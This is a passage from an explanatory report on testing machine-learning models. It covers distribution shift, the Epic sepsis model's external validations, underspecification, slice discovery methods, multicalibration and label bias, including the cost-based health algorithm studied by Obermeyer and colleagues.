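Several research teams have rebuilt well-known test sets by repeating the original collection procedure. Miller and colleagues note that small differences in collection changed models' accuracy substantially. Other test sets change the data deliberately. Yu and colleagues list image datasets that vary the artistic style, the background, the camera's location or the people shown. Most vary only one of these, they note, so a model that performs well on new backgrounds may still fail on new camera locations.

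**Edited inputs.** A developer who suspects that the model relies on the site marker can paint it out of some X-rays and into others. The lungs stay the same, so both versions have the same correct diagnosis, and the lower bound for two disagreeing models applies here too. If the model changes its answer on 30% of the pairs, its error rate over both versions is at least 15%. The developer doesn't need labels to calculate this bound, only the knowledge that the marker should not affect the diagnosis. The edit must look natural, because a smudge where the marker used to be may itself change the model's answer.

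### Failure or harder cases?

A model can score lower at a new site just because the cases there are harder. Suppose a model is right on 95% of X-rays with clear signs and 70% of those with faint signs. At the first hospital, 80% of X-rays are clear, so the overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. At the new hospital, only 40% are clear. If nothing else has changed, the accuracy there should be 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%. If the measured accuracy is 72%, the change in the mix of cases explains 10 of the 18 lost points and leaves 8 unexplained.

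Reweighting extends this calculation to many features. Each test case *x* from the old site gets the weight

*w*(*x*) = *p*_new(*x*) / *p*_old(*x*)

which is how much more common such cases are at the new site. The weighted accuracy on the old cases is the accuracy to expect there if only the mix has changed. In the example, clear X-rays get a weight of 0.5 and faint ones a weight of 3. The price is precision. With 1,000 old cases, the weighted average is only about as precise as a plain average of 500, because 200 faint X-rays carry most of the weight.

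Reweighting can correct only for recorded differences. If the new hospital's patients are also sicker in ways the data don't include, the unexplained 8 points may still be due to harder cases. The method also needs overlap between the two hospitals' patients. If the old hospital treated only adults and the new one also treats children, *p*_old is zero for the children, and reweighting the adults can't represent them.

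Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual definition of concept shift fails when some inputs occur at only one site. The definition compares how labels depend on the same inputs at both sites, but for inputs a site never has, that relation could be anything. They propose pairing cases from the two sites so that the average distance between partners is small, with an added term that makes the pairing unique. A 17-year-old at the new hospital might be paired with an 18-year-old at the old one. They calculate covariate shift from the distances between partners, and concept shift as the average difference between partners' label distributions. The calculation requires labelled cases from both sites, and its result depends on which patients the chosen distance treats as similar.

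A developer can also train a comparison model on the new hospital's data and test it on held-out cases from that hospital. If the old model scores 72% and the local one 73%, the cases are probably hard for any model of this type. If the local model scores 90%, the inputs contain useful information that the old model doesn't use or uses wrongly. However, a local model trained on few cases may score badly and make the new hospital's cases look harder than they are. A local model may also score well because it has learned a shortcut, such as the new hospital's marker. Testing it at the old hospital can hint at such a shortcut, because a model that depends on a local marker should do badly there.

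Comparing models on the same shifted data can sometimes show whether low accuracy comes from the models or from harder data. Miller and colleagues trained many models to detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals, then tested them on images from a hospital they had not seen. Among the models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the unseen one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Since some models reached 95% there, the images can be classified accurately, and the low scores are failures of the models.

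### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of medical records software, released a model to warn of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's medical centre from December 2018 to October 2019. The model calculated a new risk score every 15 minutes.

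Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of its alerts were for patients with sepsis. Just 183 of the patients it identified had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. The model's AUROC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

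Much of the gap comes from the reference labels. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan team used a definition closer to official criteria and excluded scores from after clinicians had acted. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) add in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the model used antibiotics as an input. A model can therefore look accurate by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis.

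An antibiotic order probably predicts a bill for sepsis at almost any hospital, so testing the model at ten new hospitals with Epic's definition and timing might have missed the problem. The Michigan study changed the hospital, the definition and the timing at once, so it does not show how much of the drop came from each. Singh said that the two groups defined sepsis differently and that Epic's analysis was not wrong.

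Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external validations of the first version. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments. The model raised an alert at some point in 41% of visits with sepsis, but detected only 15% within a six-hour window. Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026), in *From Algorithm to Bedside*, rightly warn that success at one external site does not guarantee success at another.

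Conditions can also change at a single site. In April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts because nurses said there were too many. As *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* points out, a different mix of patients may have made the model less accurate, but even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are overstretched. Distinguishing these explanations requires labels from the new period, because alert counts alone don't measure accuracy.

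Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on about 227,000 emergency visits and hospital stays in four health systems, using the same definition of sepsis at each. For the comparison, they set each site's alert threshold so that the model detected 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
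| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC, one result per visit | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC, every score counted separately | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Threshold needed to detect 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients with alerts who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. The old version, running silently in the background, had visit-level AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using it.

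Differences between patients explain part of the difference between sites. Michigan and the Oregon site are specialist centres where patients have long, complicated stays, and sepsis that begins in hospital is harder to predict. Sepsis was also more common at the Oregon site than in Michigan. If Michigan had had Oregon's sepsis rate and the model's accuracy for patients with and without sepsis had stayed the same, 19% of the patients with alerts would have had sepsis instead of 13%. The difference in sepsis rates therefore accounts for about half of the gap between the two sites.

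All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own past records before using it. The study therefore tested it on later patients at the same sites, and the results may not hold for a hospital that installs the model unadjusted. Following Epic's advice, the researchers also excluded patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet. The test therefore can't reveal the model's errors on these patients, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

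The reference definition counts sepsis only if doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert might appear correct because it prompted those orders. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the new version arrived, which is some evidence against a large effect.

### Underspecification

When a model fails on shifted data, it matters whether another training run would have failed in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that perform equally well on held-out data. One of their examples is a standard model of epidemics with two parameters: *β*, the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and *D*, the number of days for which people stay infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate

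*β* − 1/*D*

The values *β* = 0.3 and *D* = 10 give the same early growth rate, 0.2 per day, as *β* = 0.7 and *D* = 2. Both settings therefore fit the early data equally well, including any early days held out at random. But the share of the population infected at the peak is 30% under the first setting and about 4.5% under the second. Testing on a later period, or measuring how long patients stay infectious, would show which setting is right.

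To see whether the same thing happens in large networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, so the best and worst copies were probably about 10 points apart. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary pictures did not predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

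Their ten versions of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease also differed only in their random starting parameters. AUROCs varied more across versions on 287 images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. Two of the versions had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar types of camera but clearly different calibration on the new one, so checking calibration only on familiar images would have missed the difference.

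Defects like these are random errors because they vary from one training run to the next, although they may not appear until the inputs shift. An ensemble can detect some of them. Pairs of the ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16% of ordinary ImageNet pictures and on 51% of those in ObjectNet, a test set of familiar objects in unusual settings. Average accuracy on ObjectNet was 26%, so the disagreement gave some warning that the models were unreliable. Repeating a shifted test with several random seeds also helps separate systematic from random error, since a low average score that varies little across seeds suggests systematic error.

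### Accuracy-on-the-line

Miller and colleagues tested whether an ordinary test score can at least predict how models will compare after a shift. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to modern networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. After the transformation Φ⁻¹ described earlier, the points often lay close to a straight line. The line accounted for over 99% of the variation on rebuilt versions of the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and for 98% on the satellite images. On wildlife camera photographs from new locations, it accounted for 88% among models first trained on ImageNet but only 54% among models trained from scratch.

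These results are compatible with the ones on underspecification. Across models that range from poor to excellent, a better score on familiar data usually comes with a better score on shifted data. Among 50 copies of a model whose scores on familiar data differ by a tenth of a point, that trend almost disappears, and differences between seeds account for most of the variation in scores on shifted data.

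Models can also fall on a tight line when their errors are large, since they may all have lost 10 points. Baek and colleagues used such lines to estimate losses from unlabelled data. Someone who compares models only with one another would see the same ranking as before and might overlook an error they all share.

The tissue images are a clear exception to the pattern. Accuracy at the unseen hospital still varied widely after averaging ten training runs of each model, and also when models were first trained on ImageNet. Strong data augmentation, which artificially varies the training images, reduced this variation but did not eliminate it. The pattern also failed to hold under some artificial changes to images, such as adding random noise to each pixel.

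The correlation can even become negative. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this, and that it can also happen with shortcuts. Suppose one classifier uses only the lungs and scores 85% everywhere, while another uses only the site marker and scores 90% on a random split and 50% at the third hospital. The more a model relies on the marker, the higher it scores on the random split and the lower it scores at the third hospital, so a developer who chooses by accuracy on the random split will choose the classifier that uses the marker.

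### Fresh and altered benchmarks for language models

Language models are trained on huge collections of text, which may include questions from a published test. Splitting those questions at random does not help if they were all in the training text, so testers write new ones.

Suppose a model scores 85% on the old questions and 75% on the new ones. It may have memorised some of the old answers, or the new questions may be harder. Models whose training ended before either set was published provide a comparison. If they score 60% on both, the two sets are about equally hard, and memorisation becomes a plausible explanation for the 10-point gap. If they drop from 60% to 50%, the new set is harder. If all models lose the same amount on the Φ⁻¹ scale, a model with 85% on the old set should then score about 78% on the new one, which leaves only 3 points to explain.

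Testers can also alter existing questions. D'Amour and colleagues did this with BERT, an early language model, after training it further to rate how similar two sentences are. They had it compare a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" with "a man is walking" and with "a woman is walking", and used the difference between the two ratings to measure how strongly it associated the profession with one sex. They correlated this difference with the percentage of workers in each profession who are women. Across 100 versions of the model that differed only in their random seeds, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although all the versions agreed with human ratings about equally well on the ordinary test (0.87 to 0.90).

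The shuffled answer options in Ding's audit and the longer trivia prompts from Simhi and colleagues are more recent tests of this type.

How testers score altered questions affects what they find. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of four-option questions and always picks the first option on the rest. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four positions, it scores 60% + 40%/4 = 70%. Any shuffle that keeps them evenly spread gives the same score, so testers can't detect the habit from the average. If they instead move each correct answer through all four positions and count only the questions the model gets right every time, the score drops to 60%.

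## How can one find the subgroup on which a model fails?

Suppose a model is right on 95% of 10,000 test cases, but on only half of a subgroup of 400 and 96.9% of the other 9,600. The subgroup makes up 4% of the cases but accounts for 40% of the errors (200 of 500). You can't see this from the overall accuracy, which would also be 95% if the 500 errors were spread evenly across all the cases. Even if the model failed on every case in the subgroup, overall accuracy would still be 93%.

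Researchers call a subgroup defined by a shared property a "slice". A developer who knows what the 400 cases have in common can measure accuracy on that slice. The hard part is working out which of the many possible slices to measure.

### Testing by known attributes

The easiest approach is to group labelled test cases by something already on record, such as a patient's age or the camera used, and compare the model's accuracy across groups. External audits often group cases by sex or skin colour, but developers tend to use whatever is convenient. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) examined the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a platform for sharing model evaluations. Nearly all of the 17 grouping criteria found in these projects used existing labels, such as the language of a text, or something a short program can compute, such as its length.

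One proposal is to have a language model sort the cases by any criterion that a person can put into words. For example, a developer may suspect that a filter for toxic comments wrongly flags harmless comments about Muslims. A search for "muslim" or "islam" misses comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey. A language model that classifies each comment as related to Muslims or not can catch some of these.

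The language model will also make mistakes, which dilute the slice. If it recognises 90% of the 400 cases in the opening example and wrongly adds 5% of the cases outside that subgroup, the slice will contain 360 real members and 480 outsiders. Accuracy on the slice will then be about 77% instead of 50%, assuming the language model's mistakes are unrelated to the tested model's errors. That is low enough to reveal a problem but understates how bad it is.

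Checking one attribute at a time can miss a failure that depends on two. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that accepts all black men and white women and rejects all black women and white men. If race and sex are independent and evenly split in the population, the classifier accepts half of each sex and half of each race, so checking either attribute alone shows no disparity.

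Testing every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 combinations, so 10,000 test cases average only about ten per combination. If subgroups can also be defined by only some of the attributes, there are about 59,000 of them.

### Domino

When no recorded attribute separates the failing cases, a slice discovery method can search for them. It needs labelled cases, because it has to know which answers are wrong. It then looks for groups that have a high error rate and also share something a person would recognise. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced a method that later papers often use for comparison. It works in three steps:

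1. Embed the cases. A network trained on pictures and their captions turns each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The network does the same with text, so a picture of a snowy street ends up close to the words "snowy street".
2. Group the cases by their embeddings, their correct labels and the tested model's predictions.
3. Describe each group. The program averages the embeddings of the members and subtracts the average for their most common class. It then picks the phrase that best matches the difference from a list of thousands. For a group of birds photographed at night, the subtraction removes "bird" and leaves "night".

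The second step uses a mixture model, which assumes that each case comes from one of several groups. Let *z* be a case's embedding, *y* its label and *g* the tested model's prediction. The mixture model scores the case as

Σⱼ P(group *j*) × P(*z* | *j*) × P(*y* | *j*)^γ × P(*g* | *j*)^γ

and an algorithm adjusts the groups to make the product of these scores over all cases as large as possible. The number γ sets how much labels and predictions count compared with appearance.

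Suppose a bird detector often reports birds in pictures of empty sky. One group contains mostly skies with birds, and another group of the same size contains mostly empty skies. The correct label is "no bird" for 10% of the first group and 90% of the second, but the detector reports a bird in 90% of the pictures in each. If the detector reports a bird in a picture of empty sky whose embedding fits both groups equally well, the picture has a 50% probability of belonging to the second group with γ = 0, 90% with γ = 1, and 99% with γ = 2. A large γ separates types of error well, but it may put pictures together that look nothing alike.

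Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 problems made from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each problem, a model did worse on a known slice of the data for one of three reasons: the slice was rare in the training data, the model could rely on a correlated feature, or many of the slice's labels were wrong. Domino found 36% of these slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, the slice's name or a synonym came first among the phrases Domino suggested for it in 35% to 41% of problems, depending on the reason for the failure.

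The Domino paper also compared methods for the second step, grouping the cases, using the same embeddings for each. It measured precision-at-10, the share of a discovered group's ten most typical members that belong to the known slice. On rare and mislabelled slices in photographs, Domino's mixture model averaged 0.64, and the next best method, GEORGE, averaged about 0.31. But when a correlated feature caused the errors, Domino did worse than the much simpler method of sorting cases by label and prediction, which puts all false alarms in one group and all misses in another. In these problems most errors of one type probably had the same cause, so a clustering algorithm had little left to separate.

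The choice of embedding also affects the results. On photographs, the tested model's own activations performed almost 15 points worse than embeddings from general-purpose networks. The gap was much smaller when the model relied on a correlated feature, since its activations then probably represent that feature. No method of this kind can find a slice if the embedding scatters the slice's members among other cases. For example, an embedding that does not capture small print in the corner of an X-ray will not group the X-rays that carry a hospital's marker.

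### Later methods

Spotlight looks for dense regions of the embedding where the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, is high. GEORGE reduces the tested model's embeddings to two dimensions and clusters the cases within each class. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) instead defines a measure of a slice's coherence and searches for a slice that is both coherent and full of errors. This measure, called compactness, is the average number of a member's *k* nearest neighbours in the embedding that also belong to the slice.

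The algorithm gives each case *i* a weight *wᵢ* between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σᵢ *wᵢlᵢ* + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ *wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ*

where *lᵢ* is the loss on case *i*, and *qᵢⱼ* is 1 if case *j* is among the nearest neighbours of case *i* and 0 otherwise. A cap on the sum of the weights limits the size of the slice, and λ sets how much compactness counts. Since the method uses losses instead of class probabilities, it also works for tasks other than classification. In driving scenes, it found a slice of pictures on which a pedestrian detector scored 54% on a standard measure, compared with 71% overall. The sample pictures from this slice were all taken at night.

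Yu and colleagues ran four methods on 886 publicly available problems from the Domino benchmark. The table gives precision-at-10 as a percentage.

| Method | Correlated feature | Rare slice | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26 | 18 | 29 |
| Spotlight | 32 | 29 | 43 |
| Domino | 36 | 53 | 52 |
| Manifold compactness | 47 | 61 | 61 |

Their method also had the highest compactness, but that is weak evidence in its favour because compactness is part of what the method maximises. The precision scores are a better comparison, since they depend on known slices.

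*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., May 2026) is meant to explain errors by how the tested model reached its answers. It requires a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts that people understand, such as a bird's size, and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE changes one concept at a time and measures the size of the effect on the class prediction, which identifies the concepts most likely to cause errors. It then clusters the misclassified cases by their scores on those concepts and describes each cluster by the concepts that most affect which cases belong to it.

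The tests used four datasets with known failing groups, such as land birds photographed over water and men with blond hair. In the table, the first number is precision-at-10 and the second is purity, the share of the whole discovered slice that belongs to the known group. Both are percentages, for models that learned the concepts before the classes.

| Method | Birds | Faces | Cats and dogs | Sums of digits |
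|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 5 / 4 | 0 / 9 | 20 / 10 | 5 / 1 |
| GEORGE | 22 / 13 | 49 / 17 | 83 / 69 | 17 / 9 |
| Domino | 72 / 17 | 63 / 45 | 70 / 51 | 44 / 20 |
| CB-SLICE | 78 / 70 | 92 / 66 | 82 / 76 | 95 / 90 |

Precision-at-10 is not enough because it checks only ten members of a slice. In Domino's results on birds, most of the ten typical members belonged to the known group, but 83% of the whole slice did not.

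CB-SLICE had an advantage in these tests because the labelled concepts included properties that defined the failing groups, such as blond hair and the background behind a bird. The results give little evidence of how well it would work on a group that its concepts cannot describe. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete or noisy concept labels may make the method less effective.

Each of these papers reports that its own method did best, and a method's score can change a lot between tests. Spotlight's precision was 29% to 43% in the tests by Yu and colleagues but 0% to 20% in the table above. Researchers can compute these scores only if they already know the failing slice, so the scores do not measure whether a developer would draw the right conclusion from looking at a discovered slice.

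### Do people draw the right conclusions?

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*. They trained an image model to detect objects in everyday photographs and chose five of them: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, they took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four from a baseline that picked at random from the photographs in which the model had missed the object.

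Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 of these 60 slices without knowing which method had produced them, so that three students saw each slice. For each slice, a student saw 20 pictures with the model's errors marked in red. The student then described a group on which the model does badly and selected the pictures that matched the description.

This produced 180 descriptions. To check each one, the researchers searched for pictures of the object that fitted the description and measured the model's accuracy on up to 40 of them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the object in general. They found enough pictures to check 136 of the descriptions.

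| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions | Pictures that matched the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Domino's slices led to significantly more correct descriptions than random errors did. The difference between PlaneSpot and random errors could be due to chance. For slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, all three students gave equivalent descriptions in only 25% of cases, and all three descriptions differed in 30%.

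A description could match its slice well and still be wrong. Of the two methods' descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all their descriptions. The study was small and its participants were students describing familiar objects, so the percentages may differ for radiologists, for example. But the result is a good reason not to treat a clear theme as proof of a fault in the model.

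### Why a slice made of errors can mislead

Slice discovery methods choose cases partly because the model got them wrong, so low accuracy within a slice is weak evidence of low accuracy on other cases that fit the same description.

Suppose a model detects stop signs in 95% of photographs, whether or not there is snow. Among 1,000 snowy photographs, it misses 50 signs. A method that looks for similar pictures with many errors might return 20 snowy photographs, 16 of them misses. Anyone who looked at these 20 would conclude that the model fails in snow, since all of them show snow and the model's accuracy on them is only 20%. But its accuracy across all the snowy photographs is 95%, the same as without snow. Johnson and colleagues suspect that existing methods tend to produce such unrepresentative samples because they are designed to return sets with many errors.

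The developer has to check the description by measuring accuracy on all the snowy photographs, or on a sample chosen without regard to the model's answers. This is especially important with CB-SLICE, which clusters only misclassified cases, so every slice it returns has an accuracy of zero. One of its slices consisted of land birds that the model mistook for water birds, and the explanation included a lake in the background. But the model correctly classified about 80% of all land birds over water. Konforti and colleagues concluded that the background alone did not cause the errors, and that the model had also misjudged the birds' size.

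The extreme case is a slice made up of everything the model gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues point out that one could accuse any imperfect classifier of failing on this group. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days, eight of which turn out rainy. The forecasts look bad for the two dry days, but nobody could have known in advance which days would be dry. A slice is evidence of a systematic error only if one can identify its members without knowing the outcome.

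### Testing many slices

A slice can also look bad by chance. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 slices on which the model does no worse than elsewhere, and flags any slice whose result would occur by chance no more than 5% of the time. She should expect to flag about 50 of them wrongly. If she also tests ten slices with real faults and detects 80% of them, only 8 of about 58 flagged slices will have real faults.

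Searching for the worst slice also exaggerates the size of the problem. If each of 1,000 independent slices contains 100 cases and has a true error rate of 5%, the worst one will typically show about 13 errors, more than twice the expected 5.

One remedy is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. Suppose a slice has 100 cases and the normal error rate is 5%. Ten errors are enough for an alarm if it is the only slice tested, but 16 are needed if it is one of 1,000, so the stricter threshold will miss some real faults.

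Testing the suspicious slices again on new data is often better. The developer writes down a description of each slice, then tests it on labelled cases that were not used in the search. If she tests all 58 slices at the same threshold as before, only two or three of the 50 false alarms should be flagged again, along with about six of the eight real faults. The new data also give a fair estimate of each slice's error rate, if she doesn't adjust the descriptions after seeing the results.

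She can set the new data aside before the search begins. In the opening example, splitting the 10,000 cases in half leaves about 200 members of the failing subgroup in each half. If searching the first half finds the right description, the model will be wrong on about 100 of the 200 subgroup members in the second half, compared with about 10 in an ordinary group of that size.

### Multicalibration

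Instead of looking for failing slices one at a time, a developer can require a model to be reliable on every group in a large collection. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues propose such a requirement, called multicalibration, for models that predict probabilities. The developer chooses a class of groups, such as all groups that a combination of up to four recorded attributes can define. For every sufficiently large group *S* in the class and every predicted probability *v*, the model must satisfy

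|average true probability among members of *S* with prediction *v* − *v*| ≤ α

where α is a small tolerance. The model from earlier in the report that gave both young and older patients a 70% chance of recovery fails this test as soon as the class includes age groups.

Multicalibration requires more than a correct average prediction in each group. Suppose half of a group's members have a 20% risk of a disease and the other half have a 60% risk, but a model swaps the two. Its average prediction for the group is 40%, which is correct. But the members it gives a 60% risk have a true risk of 20%, so the model is not multicalibrated.

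Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also provide an algorithm for building a multicalibrated model. It searches for a group and a predicted value where the predictions are off by more than the tolerance, shifts those predictions towards the observed average, and repeats. Correcting predictions that are off by *d* on average for a share *p* of the population reduces the mean squared error by *pd*². For example, raising the young patients' predictions from 70% to 90% reduces it by 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. Since the squared error cannot fall below zero, the algorithm must stop after a limited number of corrections. Each correction lowers the error, which is also why making a model multicalibrated hardly reduces its accuracy.

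However, the search for a group to correct can take very long, because the running time of the algorithm's general form grows in proportion to the number of groups, which may be extremely large. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, learning a multicalibrated model is as hard as a problem called weak agnostic learning.

### Why checking every group is hard

In weak agnostic learning, an algorithm receives cases with noisy yes-or-no labels and a class of simple rules for predicting them. Perhaps no rule predicts the labels well. But if the best rule in the class beats a coin toss by some margin ε, the algorithm must find a rule that beats it by at least a smaller margin ε′:

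if the best error rate ≤ ½ − ε, then the error rate of the rule found ≤ ½ − ε′

Kearns and colleagues show that checking a finished classifier is equally hard for two properties: whether it accepts members of different groups at similar rates, and whether its false positive rates are similar. The link between groups and rules is easy to see for a classifier that accepts half of all people. Suppose a group contains a share *a* of the population, and the classifier accepts its members at a rate of ½ + *b*. Now use membership to predict the classifier's decisions, guessing "accept" for members and "reject" for everyone else. This rule is right with probability

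½ + 2*ab*

If a classifier accepts half of the population but 80% of a group that makes up 20% of the population, a rule that predicts acceptance for everyone in the group and rejection for everyone else is right 62% of the time. Finding a group that the classifier treats differently therefore amounts to finding a rule that predicts its decisions better than chance. To search for false positives, one applies the same method only to people whose correct answer is "no", because every acceptance among them is an error.

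Computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can solve weak agnostic learning in every case, even for simple classes such as combinations of yes-or-no attributes, so under standard assumptions no efficient algorithm can check groups in every case either. But ordinary learning algorithms, such as regression, often find good rules in practice. Kearns and colleagues used regression to search for unfairly treated groups in a dataset on crime with 18 protected attributes. If such a search finds a group, anyone can confirm the problem by measuring it on new data, but a failing group may still exist even if the search finds nothing.

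Computing time is a bigger obstacle than the amount of data, at least for large groups. Kearns and colleagues note that the number of cases needed to estimate rates for every combination of *d* attributes grows in proportion to *d*. Going from 10 to 20 attributes multiplies the number of combinations by about 1,000 but only doubles the data needed for a given precision.

However, their measure multiplies a group's gap by its share of the population, so it gives little weight to small groups. Applied to accuracy, it gives the subgroup in the opening example a score of 4% × 45 points = 1.8 points. A group with the same gap but 0.1% of the population scores 0.045 points. Detecting it requires 40 times the precision, and therefore about 1,600 times as many cases.

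### Groups outside the class or absent from the data

A multicalibrated model can still fail badly on a group outside the chosen class. If the class contains only groups defined by a single attribute, a classifier that accepts only black men and white women looks fair on every group in the class. Adding combinations of attributes exposes the problem, but no class helps with a property that the data do not reflect at all. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the extreme case of a bank that has recorded nothing about the members of a community except that they belong to it. The bank could not identify the creditworthy members, so it could assign every member the same probability of repaying a loan and still satisfy multicalibration.

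An unrecorded group may be detectable if it overlaps with a recorded one. Suppose the failing 4% of cases in the opening example are not labeled as a group, but make up 20% of the cases at one clinic. The error rate at that clinic is then 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 3.1% = 12.5%, compared with 5% overall. Calculating the error rate for each clinic would reveal a problem there, but not which patients it affects.

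Clustering a model's errors can't find a group that is missing from the test data, because the group contributes no errors. If a random sample of 10,000 cases contains no one from the group, we can be 95% confident that the group makes up less than about 0.03% of the population sampled. But it could still make up 10% of the patients at another hospital, and the model could be wrong about all of them. To find out, someone has to think of the group and collect labelled cases from it.

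## What if the reference labels are wrong?

Every test described so far that uses labels, whether on a random split, a new hospital or a subgroup, compares the model's answers with the reference labels and not with the truth. On a yes-or-no question, the test counts an error when either the model or the label is wrong. When both are wrong they match, and the test counts a right answer. Let *e* be the model's true error rate, *l* the share of wrong labels, and *s* the share of cases on which both are wrong. Then

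measured error rate = *e* + *l* − 2*s*

Suppose the model is wrong on 5% of cases and the labels on 4%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong on 0.2% of cases, and the measured error rate is 8.6%. If the model has learned to repeat all the labels' mistakes, both are wrong on 4% of cases, and the measured error rate is 1%. A perfect model would have a measured error rate of 4% on the same test, so a developer choosing by measured error would prefer the model that copies the labels' mistakes.

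### Three ways in which labels go wrong

Some labeling mistakes are random, such as when a tired annotator clicks the wrong button. If this happens for 10% of yes-or-no labels, regardless of the input, a model with 95% accuracy scores 86% and one with 90% scores 82%. Both scores are too low, but the better model still scores higher. A model trained on many such labels can also learn the right answers, because the correct label remains the most common one for each kind of input.

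A repeated labeling mistake does more damage than an isolated one. Suppose annotators are instructed to label a certain kind of old scar as pneumonia. All X-rays with such scars then have the same wrong label in both the training and test sets. Every network in an ensemble learns the mistake, so the networks agree with one another and with the test labels.

Labels can also accurately record the wrong quantity, like the arrests used as a proxy for crime earlier in this report. Rechecking those labels against arrest records finds no errors, because each arrest happened. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* calls the use of a biased proxy "label bias". It tells developers to ask whether their prediction target is a suitable proxy for patients' needs, a question they cannot answer from the labels alone.

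### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so many health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital.

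The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict total medical costs in the following year. The hospital treated this prediction as a measure of need. It automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. Testing each subgroup separately with cost as the label would therefore not have exposed the problem.

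The researchers also had the patients' health records, which include diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse kidney function, and more severe diabetes and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

The two results fit together because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. They had fewer operations and specialist appointments, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons including poor transport, childcare duties and lower trust in doctors. Because of this gap in spending, an algorithm that predicts costs correctly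 will underestimate how ill Black patients are.

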